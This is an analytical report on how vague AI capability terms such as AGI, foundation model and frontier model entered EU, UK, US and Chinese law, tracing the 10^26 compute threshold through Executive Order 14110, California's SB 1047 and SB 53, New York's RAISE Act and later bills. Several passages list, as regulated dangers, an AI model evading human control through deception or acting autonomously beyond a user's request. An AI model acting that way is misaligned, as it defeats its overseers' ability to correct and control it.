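# How vague AI capability terms spread through law: AGI, frontier model and general-purpose AI in the EU, UK, US and China

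## What a legal definition does and how a term can be unclear

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on a few capability terms, which classify AI by what it can do rather than by what someone uses it for. European Union (EU) legislation covers "general-purpose AI models". American lawmakers write about "foundation models" and "frontier models", and British ministers about "frontier AI". Some bills and many speeches also mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would go well beyond human ability. Unlike a rule on hiring software, which applies when an employer uses software to hire, a rule on frontier models can apply before anyone has decided what a model is for. Whether the rule applies therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model falls under the term.

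Researchers and companies coined most of these terms for purposes that had little to do with enforcement. Lawmakers then adopted them, some much more carefully than others.

### Who writes a definition, and how hard it is to change

A definition in a statute determines which companies have duties under it and how far the regulator's power extends. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) describes the usual US practice, in which Congress defines a key term to set the scope of an agency's authority and the agency then writes regulations specific enough for the firms they cover to know what is required. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) argues that a frontier-model law without a definition would lead some firms to comply needlessly and expose others to penalties for unintentional breaches. The public would also be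 harmed, through litigation and weaker protection.

An operative definition is one on which a duty, power or penalty depends. It can be statutory, written by a legislature, or regulatory, written by an agency. A statutory definition is harder to enact and amend, since opponents can stop a bill at many points, but it has more democratic legitimacy and can be challenged in court on fewer grounds. An agency usually has more expertise and can change its text sooner, but it needs authority from a statute, and it can refine the statutory wording but not override it.

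"Sooner" is relative, because a single rulemaking can take years. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates from six months to more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. An agency can skip the public-comment stage for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the procedure by statute.

American courts also review agency definitions more sceptically than they did before 2024. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, they used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Bullock and colleagues give the example of "small electric motor", a phrase Congress had defined too loosely to settle every dispute. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined it as covering motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful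 to count as small, but in 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a court today might well decide for itself which reading is better.

Policymakers can still let an agency define a term, provided they do so expressly. An American pesticide statute, for example, defines "pest" to include any organism that the administrator declares to be one, and Bullock and colleagues expect explicit delegations of that sort to survive. Leaving the delegation implied has become risky, but the introduction to *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook of legal AI definitions (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), goes too far in saying that policymakers can no longer delegate definitions to agencies.

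Many definitions have no legal force of their own, including those in recitals (the explanatory preamble of an EU law), official guidance, strategies, declarations and speeches. Some still matter a good deal. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI do not bind courts, but they show companies how the Commission will interpret the rules it enforces. The Commission can also revise them without going back to the legislature.

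Most such descriptions have less legal effect. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and the definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, where the wording has little legal effect. Some of these omissions are probably harmless, because many of the bodies involved work under older mandates that do not depend on the term. Still, counting the countries that have a definition would overstate how many have one that a regulator could use.

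### Vague, ambiguous, undefined, delegated

People tend to call any unclear legal term vague. The word covers four different conditions, and they need different repairs.

In the strict sense, a term is vague when it has borderline cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008) revisits the standard example, which comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. A rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a bicycle or a skateboard is one. Hart took this to show that rules have a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. Fuller replied that wording alone never settles a case.

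The EU's AI Act also has a core and a penumbra. It applies to a model that "displays significant generality" and competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". The model behind a large chatbot is in the core. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is outside. The Commission is less definite about image generators, saying that they typically have a narrower range of uses than language models but may still qualify.

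Vagueness need not be a drafting failure. Garner's *Ambiguity in Law* notes that drafters often choose words such as "prompt" and "reasonable" because they are broad. Endicott's *Vagueness in Law* (2000) argues that vagueness is a feature of law itself, not merely of its language, in which case redrafting could not remove it all.

An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings. In *Ambiguity and Vagueness*, the linguist Kennedy treats ambiguity as distinct from vagueness in its essential features, though the two often come up together. In a contract case that Garner cites, the parties disagreed about whether "chicken" meant only young broilers or also older stewing hens, though each meaning was clear enough on its own.

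"Frontier model" has become ambiguous in this way. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) uses the term in its ordinary sense, for a "cutting-edge, state-of-the-art, or highly capable" model. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency statute, defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model just over that threshold in 2025 will still meet this definition in 2035, when nobody would call it cutting-edge. California's legislators made the term precise by setting a number, but this also gave it a second meaning. The two meanings cause confusion only when someone carries a claim about "frontier models" from one text into another.

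An undefined term is one that a legal text uses without explaining it. Such a term can still be clear, because a court can rely on its ordinary meaning, as it could with "bicycle". AGI has little ordinary meaning to rely on. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that no agreed definition exists, and that many proposed definitions come from AI companies and become entangled with what those companies' own models can do. When the law doesn't define a term, unofficial definitions tend to appear, and they conflict. The UK's data protection regulator acknowledges that there is "no legal definition of agentic AI" (roughly, AI that acts by itself over many steps). *Mind The Gap* (2026) points out that the EU's data protection supervisor describes agentic AI as involving several agents, while a New Zealand framework requires only one.

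Words inside a definition can be undefined too. The Commission's guidelines do not explain what "competently" means, as Adams and colleagues observe, so it is unclear how well a model has to perform a wide range of tasks to meet the definition.

A law that uses a delegated term leaves someone else to define it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 imposed reporting duties on developers of "dual-use foundation models" and instructed the Department of Commerce to define and update the technical conditions that would trigger them. Until Commerce acted, a placeholder of 10^26 operations applied. A delegated term can end up more precise than a legislature would make it, but readers need a second document to know what it covers. That document may not exist yet, or may be secret, as with the classified test for the term "covered frontier model" in the executive order of June 2026.

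### Models and systems

The word "model" poses a more basic difficulty than the capability terms do. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a trained model with an interface, safety filters, standing instructions and other software. Recital 97 of the AI Act distinguishes models from systems and states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The distinction matters because one company often builds the model and another builds the product, and the Act imposes different duties on each.

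Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, checked how well official and academic texts support the distinction between models and systems. They collected more than 80 definitions by hand from governments, intergovernmental organisations, standards bodies and non-profits. They also screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 were usable. Across both collections, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting. Many of the "model" definitions described a model only in relation to a system, or covered only a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining "model" itself.

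Most official definitions trace back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and through it to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The meaning of "model" changed along the way. In the OECD's 2019 text, a model represents the system's surroundings. In 2022 the OECD merged this with what it had called the "operational logic", the part that turns inputs into decisions. By 2024 a model was "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences from inputs". This sense fits a large language model far better, but the older ones remain in the same document, where the OECD concedes that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". The ambiguity does little harm there, because the text is non-binding and its drafters expressly set liability aside. But EU legislators then aligned the AI Act's definition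 of a system with the OECD's and attached legal duties to the difference between systems and models.

Sun and colleagues propose a narrower rule for today's neural networks. They define the model as the trained parameters, meaning the numbers that training adjusts, plus the architecture that determines how the computer applies them. The system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects the parts. Under this rule, a small add-on trained to adjust a model's behaviour is part of the model. The standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot and the database the chatbot searches are part of the system. Filters that screen inputs and outputs are still hard to classify, because some of them contain trained parameters.

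A Shanghai case illustrates what can depend on the line between a model and a system built on it. In September 2025 a court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. They argued that the capacity for sexual content came with the model. The court looked at what they had added, including changed instructions and the configuration of the safety constraints. The proposed definitions lead to the same result, and the paper proposing them fairly describes the benefit as clearer analysis rather than a different verdict. It leaves open when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers' own usage is not much help. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filters at the product level.

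### Training compute

Because capability is hard to measure, several laws use a measurable stand-in, or proxy. The most common is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). This is a total rather than a speed, but even specialists can confuse the two. One heading in Adams and colleagues wrongly expands FLOPs as operations "per second".

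A rule of thumb gives the total for a standard language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to process the token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

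Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, FLOP. That is just above 10^25, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the "systemic risk" tier. It is about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California's SB 53. The model would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but would not count as a frontier model in California.

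The Commission's guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, and link it to a model with one billion parameters. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP.

The estimate covers only the main training run. Developers now use much compute in later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which SB 53 expressly includes in the total. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number of active parameters. Even so, a developer can estimate before training roughly where a model will fall relative to a compute threshold, which no capability test allows. Bullock and colleagues consider this a main advantage of compute thresholds. They consider indirectness a main weakness, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself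 a proxy for risk.

### The main instruments

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Term | Defined? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model; the same "with systemic risk" | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Commission guidelines, 2025 | General-purpose AI model | Adds an indicative figure, 10^23 FLOP | No |
| US, federal | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Yes, with details delegated | Until revocation in January 2025 |
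| US, federal | Executive order, June 2026 | Covered frontier model | By a classified test | No, voluntary for developers |
| US, California | SB 1047, 2024 | Covered model | Yes | No, the governor vetoed it |
| US, California | SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| US, New York | RAISE Act, 2025 | Frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| UK (as summit host) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI | Description only | No |
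| UK | King's Speech, 2024 | "The most powerful artificial intelligence models" | No | No |
| China | Interim Measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Generative AI | Yes | Yes |
| China | Politburo statement, April 2023 | *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (AGI or general-purpose AI) | No | No |

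## Where the terms came from before they reached the law

AGI is the oldest of the main capability terms. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, for AI that would rival the human brain and could replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. Few readers adopted the phrase. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, and Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book in 2007. Most AI researchers at the time were building programs for one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Goertzel's circle wanted a name for the field's original ambition, a machine that could learn to do nearly anything a person can.

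OpenAI made AGI a corporate goal. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company used the term mainly to state its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This made the charter's definition close to an operative one, though outsiders had no obvious way to enforce the promise.

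The charter's definition compares AI systems with people, but leaves open whether a system must outperform the average worker or the best one, and whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. What counts as economically valuable work can also change, because a task that machines do very cheaply may stop being valuable. The definition is still more testable than older talk of machines that "really think", because economists could in principle check it against the labour market.

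The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, and finds that people use "AGI", "strong AI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably. It also cites evidence that policymakers favour definitions based on human-like performance, while AI researchers favour ones based on technical function. That may help explain why AGI keeps appearing in speeches even though it is so hard to test for. The review does describe "AGI" as democratically useful, because the public can use it to hold AI companies to account for the goals they profess. For regulation, it recommends "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" instead, partly because some of these systems already exist.

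### Foundation models and general-purpose AI

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report with more than a hundred authors. The report applied the term to any model "trained on broad data" that developers can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks", and gave BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples.

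The Stanford group wanted the term "foundation model" to describe a change in how people build AI. Developers had once trained a separate model for each language task. From about 2019 they increasingly adapted one of a few large models instead, so a flaw in the shared model could pass into everything built on it. The group found "language model" too narrow and thought "self-supervised model" described a training method without conveying the wider shift. It also rejected "general-purpose model", the closest to the EU's later term, because it didn't convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting. "Foundation" conveyed both and hinted at the importance of stability and safety. The group added that nobody yet knew whether these foundations were trustworthy.

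The definition therefore depends on adaptability and sets no minimum level of ability. BERT could fill in missing words and sort texts, but it could not hold a conversation. Its larger version had about 340 million parameters, roughly a third of the one billion that the European Commission now associates with a general-purpose model. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), "foundation model" stresses a model's role in the supply chain, while "general-purpose AI" stresses the generality of its capabilities. Legislators who borrow the Stanford wording to regulate only powerful models must add a second condition. American drafters borrowed it, and Adams and colleagues trace the term into federal bills, Biden-era executive orders and California's SB 53.

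"General-purpose AI" entered the EU debate because the Commission's original AI Act proposal, of April 2021, sorted AI systems largely by intended use, and some systems had no particular intended use. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, proposed text on "general purpose AI systems", which it described as able to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition and translation. Under that draft, a system did not fall under the Act merely because it was general-purpose. A company that put one to a regulated use would take on the duties. The term therefore began as something close to an exemption for the original developer, but the final Act uses it to impose duties on that developer.

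The meaning of "general" also changed. The Slovenian list included speech recognition because companies can use it almost anywhere, but the Commission's guidelines now exclude models that only transcribe speech.

Academics also tried to tighten the wording. In a proposal first circulated in 2022, Carlos Gutierrez and colleagues defined a general-purpose AI system as one that can do several distinct tasks, or be adapted to do them, where its developers did not deliberately train it for all of them. This last condition separates a model that picks up new abilities from a bundle of single-purpose tools. The final Act also refers to "distinct tasks" but has no such condition. Neither text provides a way to count tasks, which a definition based on breadth needs. For example, translating from French and translating from German could be one task or two.

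### Frontier AI

People used the phrase "frontier AI" for several years before anyone defined it carefully. For Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), Brigitte Nerlich searched databases of news and academic articles and found the first clear uses around 2018, many of them from China. In March 2018, for example, *China Daily* reported the science minister's plans to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". In these early uses, "frontier" meant advanced, with no particular suggestion of danger.

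Two definitions from 2023 gave "frontier" more specific meanings. In May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) "loosely" defined the frontier in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* to identify the models that most needed testing for dangerous abilities. A model had to be close to, or above, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models. It also had to differ from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. They conceded that working out "average capabilities" would take many judgement calls.

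Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) published the more influential definition in July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined frontier AI as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert to design a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control. They argued for government oversight of these models, including reporting requirements and possibly licences. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion with the EU's use of it.

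The most important word in this definition is "could". Some of the proposed safeguards apply before or during training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so a definition limited to proven dangers would apply too late. With "could" in the definition, though, somebody has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules cover it. Some of the paper's authors disliked this and preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which could mean, for instance, using more training compute than any model already on the market.

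The definition also leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. The paper's example is a drug-discovery system that generated more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit such systems better, since anyone who builds one can foresee the harm.

Anderljung and colleagues called their wording too imprecise for regulation and devoted an appendix to ways of improving it. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, though the list might grow until it burdened ordinary development. A regulator could instead cover only models expected to outperform those already shown to be safe, but a better algorithm or dataset can make that comparison unreliable. The simplest option was a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. They liked its predictability but warned that better algorithms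 would make models below the threshold steadily more capable, and suggested using a formula to lower it over time. American law later used the 10^26 figure repeatedly, mostly without the formula.

Later the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and best practice. Their joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large, versatile model whose abilities exceed those of the most advanced existing models. Members had to develop and deploy such models. The definition does not mention danger, which was central to the paper three weeks earlier. Taken literally, it hardly works as an entry requirement, because a model stops exceeding the most advanced existing models once it is one of them. The British definition, repeated in the UK government's *Future risks of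 frontier AI (Annex A)*, avoids this problem with the phrase "match or exceed".

The two approaches could classify the same model differently. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, was on the frontier that summer by almost any comparison with its rivals. Yet Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their standard. They expected the next generation of models to be the first that regulators should presume met it.

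The models that meet a relative definition can change even if its wording doesn't. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) lists seven frontier models as of May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. GPT-4 was not on the list, although nobody had found it to be less capable or less risky than in 2023. Seven models from seven companies are also unlikely to be equally good, so "frontier" here includes models somewhat below the best one, and somebody has to choose how far below still counts.

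A category based on danger changes for other reasons. For instance, better defences against cyberattacks could take a model out of it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) treats the boundary as depending partly on a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. On that view, a model could become a frontier model when a customer connects it to new software. The paper also counts models at the leading edge of specialised fields, which the 2023 paper left out. This looseness is mostly harmless in a research agenda, but a company needs to know on any given day whether its legal duties apply.

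### The dispute over "frontier"

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the British government was letting industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. Making Science Public, which recounts the exchange, also gives earlier examples of the phrase. These are evidence against Stilgoe's claim if he meant that OpenAI was the first to use the words.

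He has a better case if he meant the definition that governments took up. Eight of the paper's 24 listed authors gave an AI company or its research arm as an affiliation, and four of those eight named OpenAI, which also published the paper on its website. In June 2026, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* described "frontier models" as tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story". That was fair to the extent that companies had helped to define the class of products for which they wanted rules. But they did so openly, alongside academics and non-profit researchers, and the paper warned that relying on industry expertise could bias regulation towards industry.

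The criticism of the term's effects is more substantial. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for people to reject "frontier AI". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) records three competing readings of the term, one of which is that frontier AI is hype that draws attention from actual harms to hypothetical disasters. An opinion piece in Scientific American makes a similar charge against corporate laboratories and the phrase "existential risk". Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor, connecting it to land grabs and gold rushes, in which talk of open territory served to excuse exploitation. The term also flatters companies, because a company that calls its product a frontier model is claiming to lead the field, even when it is discussing risk.

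The criticism that the dangers are imaginary has held up worst. The 2023 paper gave catastrophic cyberattack as one example, and Sexton reports that by spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because they were so effective at cyber offence and defence. The concern about attention applies even if the dangers are real, because legislators have limited time and a bill on future catastrophes may displace one on biased hiring software. The Center for Data Innovation answers that discrimination and surveillance belong in separate laws on how people use AI, and points to existing rules in Colorado, Illinois and California. That is a good reason to keep frontier laws narrow, but it is less help to people in places that have not passed such separate laws.

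The main practical argument for a narrow term is that it spares small developers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to clearly exempt models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, and suggested initially exempting any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They estimated that the compute for a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more, so a university laboratory could know without hiring a lawyer that the rules did not apply to it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that so few firms build frontier systems that a government could oversee them without greatly and rapidly expanding its staff and expertise.

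Just Security still expects smaller firms to lose out. It points to the executive order of June 2026, under which developers of covered models help the government choose the "trusted partners" that receive early access. Smaller firms escape the review but may also be shut out of the arrangement. A narrow definition favours small developers if the law attaches only duties to the term, but if it also attaches privileges, the largest companies have reason to want the label. Neither argument depends much on the word "frontier". A legislature could keep the exemption for small developers and, as Helfrich would presumably prefer, call the remaining models something else.

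## How the American definition of a frontier model was copied from text to text

Most American definitions of a frontier model contain the same number, 10^26 operations. It first had legal force in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, three months after Anderljung and colleagues suggested the figure. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. By then, drafters in California had copied the number into their own bill rather than referring to the order, so the rescission did not affect later state laws.

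### What the order contained

The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by the dangerous things it could do. In the text that Adams and colleagues reprint, such a model was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters and could be used in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse to help design a weapon.

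The words about broad data and self-supervision closely follow the Stanford definition of a foundation model. Adams and colleagues trace the rest to older controls on "dual-use" technologies, such as nuclear power and the genetics of viruses, which can serve peaceful or hostile ends.

Executive Order 14110 (2023) based its reporting duty on computing power rather than on anyone's judgement of how dangerous a model was. Its placeholder threshold covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. State legislators copied the 10^26 placeholder but not the order's definition.

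### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to "covered models". The version that reached the governor, archived online by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered any AI model above the 10^26 threshold if the computing also cost more than $100 million at market prices. It worded the threshold exactly as the order did. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the bill's threshold matched the order's while the bill was still under debate.

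SB 1047 dropped almost everything else in the order's definition, including the requirements for broad training data, a minimum parameter count and use in a wide range of contexts. It also left out the lower threshold for biological models. Taken literally, SB 1047 would have covered a weather-forecasting model if a developer had spent enough on training it.

SB 1047 moved the dangerous tasks into a separate term. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version lists them under "hazardous capability", and the final text has them under "critical harm". These terms defined which harms developers had to guard against but did not affect which models the bill covered. To determine whether a model was covered, a developer only had to count operations and dollars. This is much easier than deciding whether a model could do something dangerous, as the order's definition required,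 but it is a less informative measure of danger.

SB 1047 also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrongly gives the threshold as 10^25 operations. The bill text and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis both give 3 × 10^25.

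Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He then convened an expert working group, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), not in January 2027 as CSIS states.

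SB 53 kept the size threshold despite the reason for the veto, and mostly cut the duties instead. An intermediate version would have required the attorney general to propose a way to cover smaller developers if they came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators removed that requirement. The enacted law includes only a finding that additional legislation on smaller companies "may be needed".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model in two steps. A foundation model is an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A frontier model is a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold. This definition restores the requirement of generality, which SB 1047 lacked, and drops the $100 million cost test. The dangerous tasks are in a third term, "catastrophic risk", which covers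 a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Its list includes evading human control, which was one of the order's three examples but was missing from SB 1047's list.

SB 53 also changed the operation count to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the original run and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. Under SB 1047, the company could have argued that its model had never crossed the threshold, because the fine-tuning clause applied only to models already covered.

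When computing power is added up across training stages, a small company could slightly fine-tune somebody else's very large open model and end up with a model whose total is above 10^26 operations. SB 53 addresses this by defining a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, which excludes the small company. Some later copies changed this part of the definition.

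The revenue test is in another definition, that of a "large frontier developer", which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. CSIS is therefore not quite right to describe SB 53 as covering only models from companies with that much revenue.

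### New York before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, between California's two bills, and its text resembles that of the vetoed bill, SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covers any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Like SB 1047, it does not require the model to be general. It lists the same four safety incidents as SB 1047, in the same order, starting with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

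New York replaced SB 1047's clause on fine-tuning with one on distillation, which means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar abilities. A distilled version of a frontier model would also have counted as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks legislators added this because of DeepSeek-R1, the capable and reportedly cheap Chinese model released in January 2025. In New York, a developer counted as a "large developer" only if it had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

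Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the whole article with a new one that repeats SB 53's definitions of foundation model, frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

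The distillation clause disappeared when New York's legislators replaced their text with California's, which had no such clause. CSIS suggests that they had probably realised that naming one technique would leave out others. CSIS may be right, but the replacement is a simpler explanation. New York also lost its spending test. A start-up that has raised billions, spent them on training and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the 2025 text, but it is not one under the revenue test.

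The 2025 definitions were more specific, with more figures than the ones that replaced them. Hochul objected to the obligations, and the definitions changed because the new ones came with California's package.

### Illinois, Massachusetts and Congress

Illinois came next. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the enacted version kept the 10^26 threshold. Illinois mainly added duties, above all a yearly independent audit.

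The Illinois bill shortens California's definition of a frontier developer. The engrossed text defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits California's explicit statement that the person must have used that much computing power. A court would probably read the two versions alike, but a company that fine-tunes other people's models has slightly less certainty in Illinois.

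The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 2630* would create a chapter with the same title as California's law, the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", and the same opening definitions. CSIS reports that the compute and revenue thresholds also match California's. A House member has offered the same chapter as an amendment to another bill, in *Amendment #166 to H5562*. A different Senate text, *Senate No. 3224*, keeps the category of large frontier developer and adds independent evaluations at least every 120 days. As of June 2026, CSIS placed S. 2630 at an early stage. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois as having comprehensive frontier laws, and said all three follow "the same core regulatory template".

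In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drew up the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026. Section 101 uses California's three conditions for a foundation model and the same 10^26 threshold, which also counts later training. It adds a $50 million revenue floor for all frontier developers and keeps the $500 million floor for large ones. A company below $50 million would not be a frontier developer, whereas in California it still has some duties.

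The federal drafters also reworded parts of the definition and dropped the statement that a frontier developer must itself have used the computing power. A company with $60 million in revenue could therefore arguably become a frontier developer by lightly fine-tuning a huge open model, though a court might decide that only the original company "trained" it.

They also changed "material modifications" to "substantial modification" in the list of what counts towards 10^26. Elsewhere in section 101, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights. Releasing weights involves no training, so it makes little sense to count it towards training compute. This looks like a mistake that would be easy to correct while the text is still a draft.

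### Michigan's different test

Michigan's H.B. 4668 sets its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. According to CSIS, it applies to developers that have spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all their models over the previous 12 months. As of June 2026, CSIS described the bill as "not close to final approval".

If a company spends $150 million on computing in a year, including $20 million on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, Michigan's bill would apply but California's law would not, because the model is at half the law's threshold. CSIS infers that the Michigan bill's drafters wanted to cover models like DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million but came out of much more expensive research.

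Even this bill may not be wholly independent of the others. The RAISE Act, as first introduced in the New York State Senate, used the same two figures in its developer test, $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. This suggests a common source, though it is much weaker evidence than a shared sentence would be.

| Text | Which models | Test of the developer's size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
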